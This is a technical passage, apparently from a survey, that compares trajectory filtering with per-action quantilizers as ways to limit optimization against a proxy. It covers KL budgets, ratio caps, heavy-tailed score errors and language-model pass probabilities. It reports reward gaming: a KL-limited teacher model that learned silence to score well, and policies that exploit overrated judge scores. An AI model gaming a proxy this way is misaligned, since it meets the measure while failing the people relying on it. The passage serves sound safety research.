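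These results show that ranking single actions can work better than ranking whole runs, but they don't settle which is safer. Programs rather than people produced the recordings. For each result, the researchers chose the highest-scoring of several settings, averaged over three random seeds, so the two methods may have departed from the recorded behavior by very different amounts. In the robot tests, they also had the policy always take its most likely action. Taylor's bound therefore doesn't cover the tested policies, just as it didn't cover Carey's Hopper clone.

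### Deciding once or deciding afresh

Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can matter whether an agent chooses once at the start or again at every step. They study agents that try to improve a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the average. These goals are not *dynamically consistent*, meaning the best plan at the start can include steps that no longer look best when the agent reaches them.

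Suppose a game show contestant wants the highest prize that she can win at least half the time. She has a 40% chance of winning $10,000 immediately. If she doesn't, she can take $3,000 or gamble on a 20% chance of $10,000. Before the show, gambling is the better plan, because it brings her total chance of $10,000 to 52%. But if she decides again after missing the first prize, she takes the $3,000, because the gamble would probably leave her with nothing. The prize she can expect at least half the time then drops from $10,000 to $3,000.

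Decision theorists call sticking to the original plan *resolute* choice and choosing again at every step *consequentialist* choice. Gilbert and Weng prefer resolute choice for quantile goals, because choosing again can lead to worse results by the agent's own standard. They also mention a compromise, in which the agent commits at the start to a plan that does reasonably well from every later point.

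Their analysis is about an agent's goals, not quantilizers, but the two selection methods differ in a similar way. In the ten-choice task, the filter keeps runs that score 8 or more. After two choices, there are 256 ways to continue. The filter keeps 37 of them if both choices were the better ones, but only one if both were the worse ones. Selecting the best 5.5% of continuations separately from each position would keep 14 in both cases.

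A filter therefore selects hardest among people who have fallen behind, which is why the stuck couriers ran red lights. A per-action quantilizer always keeps the same fraction of actions, so it selects equally hard whether someone is behind or ahead. Someone who has already made eight better choices passes the filter whatever they do next, so the filter leaves their last two choices at the ordinary human rates, while the quantilizer still favors the better option.

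### Tokens, blocks and whole answers

For a language model, an "action" could be one token (a word or part of a word), a block of text or a whole answer. Jermyn's version in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* selects whole answers. Drawing N drafts and keeping the best one makes any particular text at most N times as likely as it was under the model alone, because a text can be chosen only if it is among the drafts. If the system drafts one block at a time, the same limit applies to each block, and the limits multiply across blocks.

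This makes smaller units much cheaper to select from. For an answer of 300 tokens, drawing ten candidates for each unit always means generating 3,000 tokens, but the cap on the whole answer depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit of selection | Selections per answer | Largest possible increase for a whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 10 |
| Block of 100 tokens | 3 | 1,000 |
| Single token | 300 | 10³⁰⁰ |

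Selecting whole answers with a cap of 1,000 would require 1,000 drafts, or 300,000 tokens. Drafting in blocks therefore partly answers Jermyn's objection that stronger selection takes too much compute. It doesn't answer his other objection, that stronger selection is more dangerous, because the cap goes up just as fast.

Single tokens also don't fit Taylor's independent games well, because the harm in a text usually comes from how the words combine. A set of dangerous instructions can consist entirely of common words. Blocks have the same problem whenever the meaning of one depends on another. The system also has to rank unfinished text by predicting how it will turn out, whereas a judge can read a whole answer.

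The additive guarantee is most plausible when each unit includes all the actions that could be harmful in combination. The shop could treat each email as a unit if refunds were only an expense, but when 20 refunds can freeze its account, the smallest safe unit is a day.

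## How the selection budget spreads across steps

A filter that keeps the best 10% of runs moves them ln(10) = 2.30 nats away from the human distribution, however long the task is. Each step's share of this selection budget depends on how much that step affects the chance of a good result.

### Dividing the total

The probability of a run is a product of many factors. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action given the history so far and the environment's probability of the next state. In a deterministic environment an action always has the same result. If every run also starts in the same state, the environment's factors all equal 1, and filtered runs differ from human ones only in their action probabilities. With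 h for the history, S for the filtered distribution and D for the human one,

ln( S(τ)/D(τ) ) = Σ ln( S(a|h)/D(a|h) ),

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory τ. Averaging over the kept runs turns the left side into the KL divergence between whole runs. Each term on the right becomes the KL divergence between the filtered and the human choice at that step, averaged over the histories that lead up to it in the kept runs:

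KL(kept runs‖human runs) = Σ E[ KL( S(·|h)‖D(·|h) ) ].

This is the *chain rule* for KL divergence. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, use it to train robot controllers, because it lets them compare two controllers over a whole movement by comparing their choices at each step. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines the distance between two policies as the right-hand side, and uses it to bound how far a clone can be from its demonstrator.

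For a filter with a clean cut, the left side is ln(1/p). *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) lists this identity and the chain rule next to each other among its basic facts, and together they give

ln(1/p) = Σ E[ KL( S(·|h)‖D(·|h) ) ].

So whatever the filter spends at one step, it can't spend at another. (In a random environment the sum has an extra term, because the filter also selects for luck.)

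### The pass probability

To see how the budget spreads across steps, we need the filtered probability of each action. Let g(h) be the *pass probability*, the chance that a human continuing from history h reaches an outcome good enough to keep. At the start of the task, g equals p. When the run ends, g is 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 otherwise.

Consider all the human runs that share a history h. A fraction D(a|h) of them continue with action a, and of those a fraction g(h,a) pass, where g(h,a) is the pass probability after the action. So the runs that take a and pass make up D(a|h)·g(h,a) of the total, while the runs that pass by any route make up g(h). Dividing gives the filtered rule:

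S(a|h) = D(a|h) · g(h,a) / g(h).

The filtered probability of an action is its human probability times the pass probability after it, divided by the pass probability before it. An action that doubles the chance of passing becomes twice as likely, and one that leaves that chance unchanged keeps its human probability.

The first step of the ten-choice task is easy to check. The filter keeps runs that score 8 or more, so p = 56/1,024. After a better first choice, a run needs seven more from the remaining nine, and 46 of the 512 continuations have that many. After a worse first choice it needs eight, and only 10 of the 512 do. The filtered chance of the better option is therefore

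0.5 × (46/512) / (56/1,024) = 46/56 = 82%,

which agrees with a direct count of the survivors.

Physicists use the same rule to simulate rare events. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) derives it for a general weighting of trajectories, which includes filtering as the case where every weight is 0 or 1. One of the paper's examples is a walker that steps up or down with equal probability, filtered to keep only walks that end at the starting height and never go below it. Of the 1,024 possible ten-step walks, 42 qualify. When the filtered walker is back at its starting height before the end, a step down has a pass probability of zero, so it always steps up. Higher up, the odds of each step depend on its height and the time left.

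A softer version of this rule appears in reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving a base policy. Tirumala and colleagues show that the best policy gives each action its base probability times exp(Q − V), where Q and V are the values after and before the action, including future penalties. The filter has the same form if the log pass probability replaces the value.

### What each step adds

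Taking logs of the filtered rule gives the cost of a single action:

ln( S(a|h)/D(a|h) ) = ln g(h,a) − ln g(h).

Over a surviving run, the changes in log pass probability at each step add up to ln(1/p), because the log pass probability starts at ln(p) and ends at ln(1) = 0. Averaged over the surviving runs, the change at each step equals the KL divergence at that step, which is how much of the ln(1/p) selection budget the filter uses there.

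The pass probability needn't rise steadily within a single run. One survivor of the ten-choice task makes its two worse choices first, which lowers its pass probability from 5.5% to 2.0% and then to 0.4%. All eight remaining choices must then be better ones, and each doubles the pass probability. The two worse choices contribute −1.03 and −1.61 nats, and the eight better ones contribute 0.69 each, for a total of 2.91. The flawless run reaches the same total in its first eight choices, and its last two add nothing.

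Across the 56 surviving runs, average use of the selection budget rises from 0.22 nats on the first choice to 0.45 on the last, even though the better option has an 82% share at every step. The last choice uses more because, after filtering, it depends much more on the choices before it. In 36 of the runs, the person has already made two worse choices and must finish with a better one, which uses 0.69 nats. In the other 20, the filter allows either option, so the last choice uses none.

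### One decisive choice

Now suppose a doctor makes ten choices while treating a patient with a rare disease. The first is whether to order the one test that detects the disease, which doctors do 5% of the time. Only this choice affects the outcome. The other nine are choices like which arm to draw blood from, and doctors split evenly on each.

A filter that keeps only the successful cases has p = 5% and a budget of ln(20) = 3.00 nats. The probability of passing the filter is 5% before the first choice, 100% after the right test and 0% after any other. The filter therefore uses all 3.00 nats on the first step, and every case it keeps starts with the right test. The pass probability doesn't change after that, so the remaining nine choices occur in the same proportions as in the human data. If the decisive choice came seventh instead, the filter would use none of its budget on the first six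 steps and all 3.00 nats on the seventh.

A per-action quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any action, so it orders the right test 10% of the time and uses only 0.02 nats at that step. It can't shift selection to this step from the nine other choices, because q is the same everywhere. To order the right test every time, it needs q = 0.05, which then also applies to the choice of arm. With perfect forecasts, both arms tie and the quantilizer can leave them at their human rates, but with slightly noisy forecasts, it always picks the arm with the higher forecast. Doing this for all nine irrelevant choices uses 6.24 nats, more than twice as much as the choice that matters.

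An engineer who uses the filter doesn't have to know which choice is decisive, because that choice will be more common in the successful runs. With few runs, though, other choices can also be more common by chance. The filter keeps about 50 of 1,000 cases, and among 50 doctors the share who draw blood from the left arm can easily be 40% or 60% by chance. A clone would learn this chance imbalance along with the test.

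Making an action certain when a human would take it with probability r uses ln(1/r) nats. That is 0.69 nats when r is 50%, 3.00 when it is 5% and 6.91 when it is 0.1%. A budget of 2.30 nats is therefore enough to make only about three 50% choices certain.

### Dilution over long tasks

Most long tasks have no single decisive step. If the result depends a little on each of many choices, a fixed selection budget spread over all of them changes each one very little.

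*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result, makes this exact. If two distributions are k nats apart, no event can differ in probability between them by more than √(k/2). A filter has an average of ln(1/p)/n nats per step over n steps, and since the square root grows ever more slowly, the total shift is largest when every step gets an equal part. The average shift per step is therefore at most

√( ln(1/p) / (2n) ).

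The limit shrinks with the square root of the length, so a task 100 times as long allows a tenth of the shift. For a person who makes n independent even choices, where the filter keeps the 10% of runs with the most better choices, the numbers are:

| Choices | Budget per choice (nats) | Share of better choices after filtering | Largest share the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 76.6% | 83.9% |
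| 100 | 0.023 | 58.8% | 60.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.00023 | 50.9% | 51.1% |

The filter gets fairly close to the limit, so inefficiency doesn't explain its small effect over long tasks. The effect is small because the best 10% of people who make 10,000 even choices aren't very different from the rest, picking the better option only about 88 more times than average.

Complexity theorists have long relied on this effect. They study games played in many copies at once, and they need to know how much winning some copies reveals about the others. *Parallel repetition* gives a lemma, credited to Ran Raz, that conditioning k independent variables on an event W shifts them by a total of at most √(k·log(1/Pr[W])). Its example is nearly the same as the ten-choice task: fair random bits, conditioned on at least a certain share of them being ones. *Parallel Repetition For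 All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) states the bound per variable, as an average shift of order √(log(1/P)/n) for n variables and an event of probability P.

To match the ten-choice task's 82% share in a longer task, the filter would need at least 0.22 nats of selection per choice. Over 100 independent choices, that adds up to 22 nats, so the filter could keep at most one run in about four billion.

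Dilution is much weaker when people differ in skill. Suppose one demonstrator in ten is an expert who picks the better option 90% of the time, and the others pick it half the time. Over 10,000 choices, the experts pick the better option about 9,000 times and everyone else about 5,000 times, so the best 10% of runs are the experts' runs. Keeping only those runs raises the share of better choices from 54% to 90%. The same 2.30 nats of selection raised it by less than one percentage point when everyone was equally skilled.

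The chain rule still holds here because the human probabilities are conditional on the history. Someone who has made nine better choices out of ten is 82% likely to be an expert, so their next choice will probably be an expert's choice with or without a filter. A run like this has used 2.1 of its 2.3 nats in its first ten choices. The budget for each later step is tiny, but a larger one isn't needed because filtering has in effect already determined who does the task.

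This is probably why %BC performed about as well as QFIL on the robot datasets that mixed in expert runs, even though the runs were long. If all the runs came from one demonstrator with an ordinary mix of good and bad moments, there would be much less difference between runs for the filter to select on.

### Pass probabilities in language models

Researchers can measure a language model's pass probability partway through an answer, which would be hard to measure for a doctor halfway through a case. They stop the model after some token, have it finish the answer many times from there, and count how often the answer is correct. The fraction of correct answers estimates g for a filter that keeps correct answers, with the model in place of the human demonstrators. The model's own random choices are the only source of chance, so the deterministic version of the chain rule applies.

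Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for competition mathematics in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, mostly with 128 continuations from each point. They call the quantity the *potential*. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of correct answers to the AIME 2024 problems contained a sharp rise in potential within a short stretch of text. They conclude that a few key steps account for most of the difficulty. A filter would use much of its budget on those steps, as it does on the doctor's test.

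They also prove that the average potential of correct answers never falls from one token to the next, and are surprised that individual curves are so erratic. Only 15% to 45% of the correct answers had a steadily rising curve. These findings are compatible, since a surviving run in the ten-choice task can make a worse choice and lose more than half of its pass probability while the average over all survivors keeps rising. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) also reports large differences in how models reach an answer, even among texts that end with the same answer. The filter gives every kept answer the same total selection budget but can divide it across steps very differently in each.

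In some correct answers, the potential stayed near zero until the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these to guessing. Such answers made up 20% of the correct ones from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and none of those from Qwen3-32B. When an answer is a lucky guess, almost all of the filter's selection budget goes to the last few tokens. Filtering then makes the right number more likely without improving the reasoning that should have led to it.

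A single token can greatly change the probability of success. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) estimated this probability after every token, using 64 continuations each time, and looked for sudden drops. In one answer by Qwen3-4B, one token cut the probability from 0.69 to 0.34 and a later one cut it from 0.44 to 0.16. By the filtered rule, a filter would make the first token about half as likely as before and the second about a third as likely. The model then identified its mistake, and the success probability recovered to 0.80. About a third of the answers with at least one such drop still ended correctly.

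To check that the drops were real, researchers drew new continuations of incorrect answers from just before and just after the token where the first drop occurred. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, 60% of new attempts succeeded from just before that token and 23% from just after it.

Not every drop that Ko and colleagues report can be real, though. Between 9% and 48% of their cliff tokens, depending on the model, had a probability above 99% when the model produced them. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. A token with a probability above 99% makes up nearly all of that average, so the success probability after it can't be more than one percentage point lower. The test required a drop of at least 18 points. The most likely explanation is noise, since 64 continuations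 give only a rough estimate and a long answer gives many chances for two neighboring estimates to differ. Noise would also help explain why training the models to avoid these tokens improved accuracy less than training on the other cliffs did. Ko and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the models' near-certainty about these tokens.

With a filter, the pass probability before an action is the average of the pass probabilities after each action people might take, weighted by how often they take it. A habit people follow 99% of the time therefore can't lower the pass probability much. If almost everyone makes the same mistake, the pass probability is already low before they make it, and the filter can select only the rare people who do something else.

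The decisive tokens aren't always the unlikely ones. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that the text changes course there. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, gives an example in which GPT-4o solved a mathematics problem 31% of the time. A filter that kept only the correct answers would have a budget of 1.17 nats. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31 and made success likely, and later wrote a token with a probability of 0.12 that put the solution at risk again.

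Training the model on this whole answer as a good example would also have strongly reinforced the harmful token, because it was so unlikely. The engineers avoided this by training on single tokens that changed the success probability. A trajectory filter needs many kept answers to solve the same problem. Over thousands of them, the harmful token is rarer than in the original answers, as the filtered rule predicts, but in a handful it may be just as common.

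### Where tuned models depart from their base

Other measurements compare a model before and after training. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) does this for a 32-billion-parameter model trained separately with two reinforcement learning methods, DAPO and SimpleRL, on problems with checkable answers. Given the same text, the original and trained models made nearly identical next-token predictions at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and rose a little again near the end.

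They then tested whether the few differences mattered. They let the original model write, but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Some of the results:

| Problems and training method | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy with the changed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
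| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |

Conversely, when the original model chose about 29 of the tokens in each of the SimpleRL model's answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.5% back to about 8%. Where the trained models differed strongly from the original, their most likely token was still among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

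A filter would also have to leave most tokens nearly unchanged, because its selection budget is small. On a problem that the original model solves 8.2% of the time, keeping only the correct answers uses ln(1/0.082) = 2.5 nats. The answers in the SimpleRL test were about 1,000 tokens long, so the filter would have an average of 0.0025 nats per token, enough to shift the average prediction by at most 3.5 percentage points. How evenly the budget is spread across tokens depends on the pass probabilities, and the findings of Bachmann and colleagues suggest that much of it would go to a few tokens.

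The experiment is only indirect evidence about filtering. Reinforcement learning selects repeatedly from a model that keeps changing, so its total divergence from the original model has no fixed limit like ln(1/p). The researchers also measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that is never more than about 0.69 nats. It helps locate where two models differ, but its values don't add up over steps to the divergence between whole answers, so we can't use them to work out how large a budget the training used.

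Trajectory filtering ends with ordinary imitation. The Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, and changed them throughout the answer. This may have little to do with selection, because if someone else wrote the texts, the model also has to learn that writer's vocabulary and habits, which affect nearly every sentence. The same problem arises if engineers compare a clone of filtered human runs with a general language model instead of with a clone of all the human runs.

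To settle the question, a study could train one clone on all the runs and another on the best 10%, then measure the KL divergence between them at every step along runs by the second. If both copied their data perfectly and the task was deterministic, the steps would add up to 2.30 nats. A larger total would mean the second clone had learned something besides the selection, such as the accidents of a small sample. None of these studies made that comparison, and measuring pass probabilities alongside it would take a lot of time. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 processors for 1,610 pairs of models and problems, or about two and a half hours per pair. For human demonstrators, someone would have to repeatedly put dozens of people in the same half-finished situation and let each of them continue to the end.

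## What each method gains and risks at an equal budget

A fair comparison gives both methods the same selection budget, but the result depends on how the engineer measures that budget. In the ten-choice task, the filter has the higher mean score if both methods have the same ratio cap over the whole run, but the per-action quantilizer does if both have the same KL divergence.

| Method | Better choices | Mean score | KL (nats) | Ratio cap, whole run |
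|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, scores of 8 or more | 82.1% | 8.21 | 2.91 | 18.3 |
| Quantilizer with the filter's cap (q = 0.748) | 66.9% | 6.69 | 0.58 | 18.3 |
| Quantilizer with the filter's mean (q = 0.609) | 82.1% | 8.21 | 2.24 | 143 |
| Quantilizer with the filter's KL (q = 0.58) | 86.1% | 8.61 | 2.91 | 230 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.5 | 100% | 10 | 6.93 | 1,024 |

The quantilizer takes the better option with probability b = 0.5/q, so its mean score is 10b. It inflates the flawless run the most, by 1/q at each choice, which makes the cap on the whole run (1/q)¹⁰. The choices are independent, so their KL divergences simply add up:

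KL = 10 · [ ln 2 + b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b) ].

Setting (1/q)¹⁰ to 18.3 gives q = 0.748. Setting the KL divergence to 2.91 nats gives b = 86.1% and q = 0.58. Matching the filter's mean requires b = 82.1%. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer always produces the flawless run, which people produce once in 1,024 tries.

Filtering whole runs is the best possible method under the cap, and quantilizing each action is the best possible under the KL limit. Taylor's optimality result, applied to whole runs, means that no policy with a cap of 18.3 can average more than 8.21. For KL, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that the best distribution under a KL penalty is an *exponential tilt*, which multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β sets the strength of selection. In the ten-choice task, every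 better choice adds one point and so multiplies a run's weight by the same e^β, whatever the other choices are. The tilt therefore favors the better option equally at every step, as the quantilizer does. At 2.91 nats, e^β is 6.2, and no policy with that KL divergence can average more than 8.61.

With the same KL as the filter, the quantilizer gains an extra 0.4 points but produces the flawless run 22% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the filter. If that run causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, the average harm is 225 units under the quantilizer and 17.9 under the filter. The quantilizer also scores below 8 in 15% of its runs, which the filter never does.

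The quantilizer's advantage under KL depends on all ten choices mattering equally. When only the doctor's first choice mattered, the filter did better under either limit. It used 3.00 nats to make the right test certain. With slightly noisy forecasts, a quantilizer with the same 3.00 nats orders that test only 9% of the time, because it uses nearly all of them to choose which arm to draw blood from. With the filter's cap of 20, the quantilizer orders the test 7% of the time.

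### Protection against rare disasters

Suppose people cause some disaster once in a million runs. A ratio cap of 18.3 then allows at most 18.3 disasters per million runs, or 0.0018%. Knowing only that a policy has a KL divergence of 2.91 nats gives a much weaker guarantee.

Let P(E) be the human probability of the disaster and Q(E) its probability under the policy. Sorting runs into those with the disaster and those without, and ignoring every other difference between them, can't increase the KL divergence. So

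KL(Q‖P) ≥ Q(E) ln( Q(E)/P(E) ) + (1 − Q(E)) ln( (1 − Q(E))/(1 − P(E)) ).

The terms that involve only Q(E) add up to at least −ln 2, with the minimum at Q(E) = 50%. The term (1 − Q(E)) ln( 1/(1 − P(E)) ) is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ Q(E) ln( 1/P(E) ) − ln 2.

Rearranging gives Q(E) ≤ (2.91 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 26%. This bound is nearly tight. A policy that causes the disaster in a quarter of its runs, and otherwise acts as people do when they avoid it, has a KL divergence of 2.89 nats and a ratio cap of 250,000.

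| How often people cause the disaster | Most that a cap of 18.3 allows | Most that 2.91 nats allows, by the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in a thousand | 1.8% | 52% |
| 1 run in a million | 0.0018% | 26% |
| 1 run in a billion | 0.0000018% | 17% |

If a disaster is a thousand times rarer among people, its worst-case probability under a ratio cap is also a thousand times lower, but under a KL limit it falls only with the logarithm of the human probability. To guarantee a worst case of 0.0018% through KL alone, the engineer would have to set the limit at about 0.00004 nats, which allows a mean score of at most 5.01 in the ten-choice task.

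The 26% figure doesn't apply to either method in the table, because both have ratio caps. The quantilizer with a cap of 230 allows a one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.023% of the time. The weakness affects systems with only a KL limit. These include many language models, which engineers commonly train to get high scores from a model of human preferences, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

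### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the score. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. Their answer depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the scores of ordinary runs are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

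Suppose the chance that a human run scores above t is 1/t³, for any t ≥ 1. The average human score is then 1.5, and one run in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A policy that reaches such a score once in 10,000 runs, and otherwise copies people, has an average score above 100. Its KL divergence from the human distribution is only 0.003 nats. If the enormous scores are errors, the policy is no better than a human in 9,999 of every 10,000 runs and may be much worse in the other one. Kwa and his coauthors call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

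A ratio cap rules out this policy, which increases the frequency of scores above a million by a factor of 10¹⁴. With a cap of 18.3, the average score can't exceed 18.3 × 1.5, or about 27.

The result applies to both whole runs and single steps. Kwa and colleagues change the probabilities of whole runs, then construct a policy that picks one action at a time and produces runs with those probabilities. Their proof assumes that each action has a fixed result and that the score depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes a text. By the chain rule, if the KL divergence of the whole run is close to zero, the average divergence per step is too.

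If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, selecting harder on the score can raise the true value without limit. The exponential tilt multiplies probabilities by e^(β × value) × e^(β × error), and with independence the error factor doesn't affect how the tilt changes the true values. Light tails aren't enough without independence, even if the errors average zero at every true value. In one counterexample, the score is exact for unusually good or bad outcomes but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then come from ordinary outcomes with lucky errors, so selecting for them gains nothing.

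The filter also has trouble with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the kept runs approaches the average for all runs as the threshold rises, because a very high score nearly always comes from a large error. The ratio cap still limits hidden cost, but an engineer who keeps the top 0.1% accepts up to 1,000 times the human hidden cost for almost no benefit.

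Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have such tails in two open models that score text, including Starling 7B-alpha, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They then used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling rated highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL exist, and training may not find them.

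### Limits between KL and the ratio cap

Rényi divergences range from KL (order 1) to the log of the ratio cap (order infinity), and a limit on a divergence of an order in between penalizes extreme ratios more than a KL limit does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for many heavy-tailed scores. The result covers scores whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. The 1/t³ example falls too slowly to qualify, but a ratio cap works there because it requires only a finite average.

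They also work out the best policy under each limit. For order α, it discards every response that scores below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of each one above it by a factor proportional to

(score − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

At order 2, the factor grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, and every response above the threshold gets the same factor. If a response is a whole run, this is the trajectory filter's rule. An engineer can therefore move gradually from the exponential tilt to a hard cutoff by raising the order.

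In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed scores and with deliberate attacks on the scoring model, Zhang and colleagues found that higher orders reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to a more trusted score. Their theorem limits how much the proxy can rise but doesn't guarantee that the true value will rise.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares limits on KL divergence with limits on chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to order 2, in five test environments. Limiting chi-squared divergence often prevented more exploitation of the proxy than limiting KL. These limits apply to states and actions within a run. Limiting which states a policy visits worked better than limiting which actions it chooses in each state.

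### Staying close to a copy of people

A KL limit protects even less when the base is a learned copy of people. If people never press a certain button, a copy that presses it once in a million times is still an excellent copy. A policy identical to the copy has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this example to show that small divergences between people and the copy, and between the policy and the copy, don't guarantee a small divergence between the policy and people.

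Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. The records fit the theory that people act normally until some unprecedented event and then maximize the score, so the imitator can't rule that theory out. If a policy waits for such an event and then maximizes the score, its KL divergence from the imitator depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the score and the event, not on how safe the people were or how long the policy runs. More training data helps extremely slowly, since it only makes the simplest unprecedented event a little more complicated.

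The theorem uses the total KL divergence over the system's whole lifetime, and the experiment used the total over an episode. Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, with at most 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model over 256 tokens. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence had started, the original model assigned a high probability to more silence, so most of the KL budget went to the first few replies. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

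Ten nats of KL divergence is enough for a policy to always do something that the original model does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the policy's behavior was probably much further from people's than from the model's. They advise measuring total KL divergence rather than the average per token. When they lengthened the conversation and kept the total the same, the average fell, but the policy was silent at least as often.

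A ratio cap measured against a copy doesn't directly limit how far the policy strays from human behavior either, but it limits the harm better. If the copy presses the forbidden button in one run per million, a policy with a cap of 18.3 presses it in at most 18.3 runs per million. Any hidden harm is likewise, on average, at most 18.3 times what the copy would cause on its own. This matters most for the per-action quantilizer, because it relies on such a copy at every step.

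Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale.

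Clones can also be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones that predict a bell curve of actions for each state. In states far from the demonstrations, the curve became extremely narrow, even where its center was a poor guess. The KL penalty at each step includes the squared distance from that center divided by twice the curve's variance, so a curve a tenth as wide makes this part of the penalty 100 times as large. The penalty was therefore too strict where the clone had the least data, and learning became slow and unstable in their experiments. This is a problem for training and isn't evidence about hidden cost.

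### Replies and remedies

KL limits can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude proxy can improve on current performance if the KL penalty on the choice among whole policies is strong enough. The proof shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the engineer's proxy is suitable.

A large KL divergence isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved language models trained on an ordinary proxy, but that models trained on a deliberately pessimistic score performed well despite a large KL divergence from their starting point. The divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but whether the move was good depends on the score.

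Dandapanthula and colleagues also try to improve the score, in a setting where a language model rarely produces bad outputs but a judge overrates them. Checking ordinary outputs seldom reveals the error, yet training with a KL penalty can make the bad outputs dominate. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of bad output, together making up 0.1% of what the model writes, and each kind needs its own expert label. By their theorem, about 20,000 labels are enough to find all of them with 95% probability if experts check outputs that training might amplify. If experts check ordinary outputs instead, even 1.8 million labels would leave errors that strong enough training could exploit. On clinical notes and a test of flattery, the targeted checking reduced exploitation, while checking ordinary outputs did not. These results treat each output as a single choice.

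*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the ratio directly and chooses the cap from data. The user sets an acceptable rate of harm, such as the share of medical claims that are false. The method reweights records from a safe policy to estimate the harm at different caps, corrects for the limited amount of data, and picks a cap that keeps the expected rate within the user's limit. The cap applies to each action in its context, and an action can be a whole answer or a proposed protein. This could replace the arbitrary choice of p or q for harms that somebody has recorded, but for unmeasured harms the engineer still has to rely on Taylor's multiple of the human average.

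## When chance decides the outcome

A delivery can be fast because the driver chose a good route or because every traffic light was green. A filter that keeps the fastest deliveries selects for both, but a clone can copy only the route. In a random environment, part of the filter's selection is therefore wasted on luck, which the clone can't reproduce.

### The luck term

Filtering changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the person's choices. Let P(·|h,a) be the environment's probabilities for the next state after history h and action a, and let S(·|h,a) be the same probabilities among the kept runs. If every run starts in the same state, the chain rule becomes

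ln(1/p) = Σ E[ KL( S(·|h)‖D(·|h) ) ] + Σ E[ KL( S(·|h,a)‖P(·|h,a) ) ].

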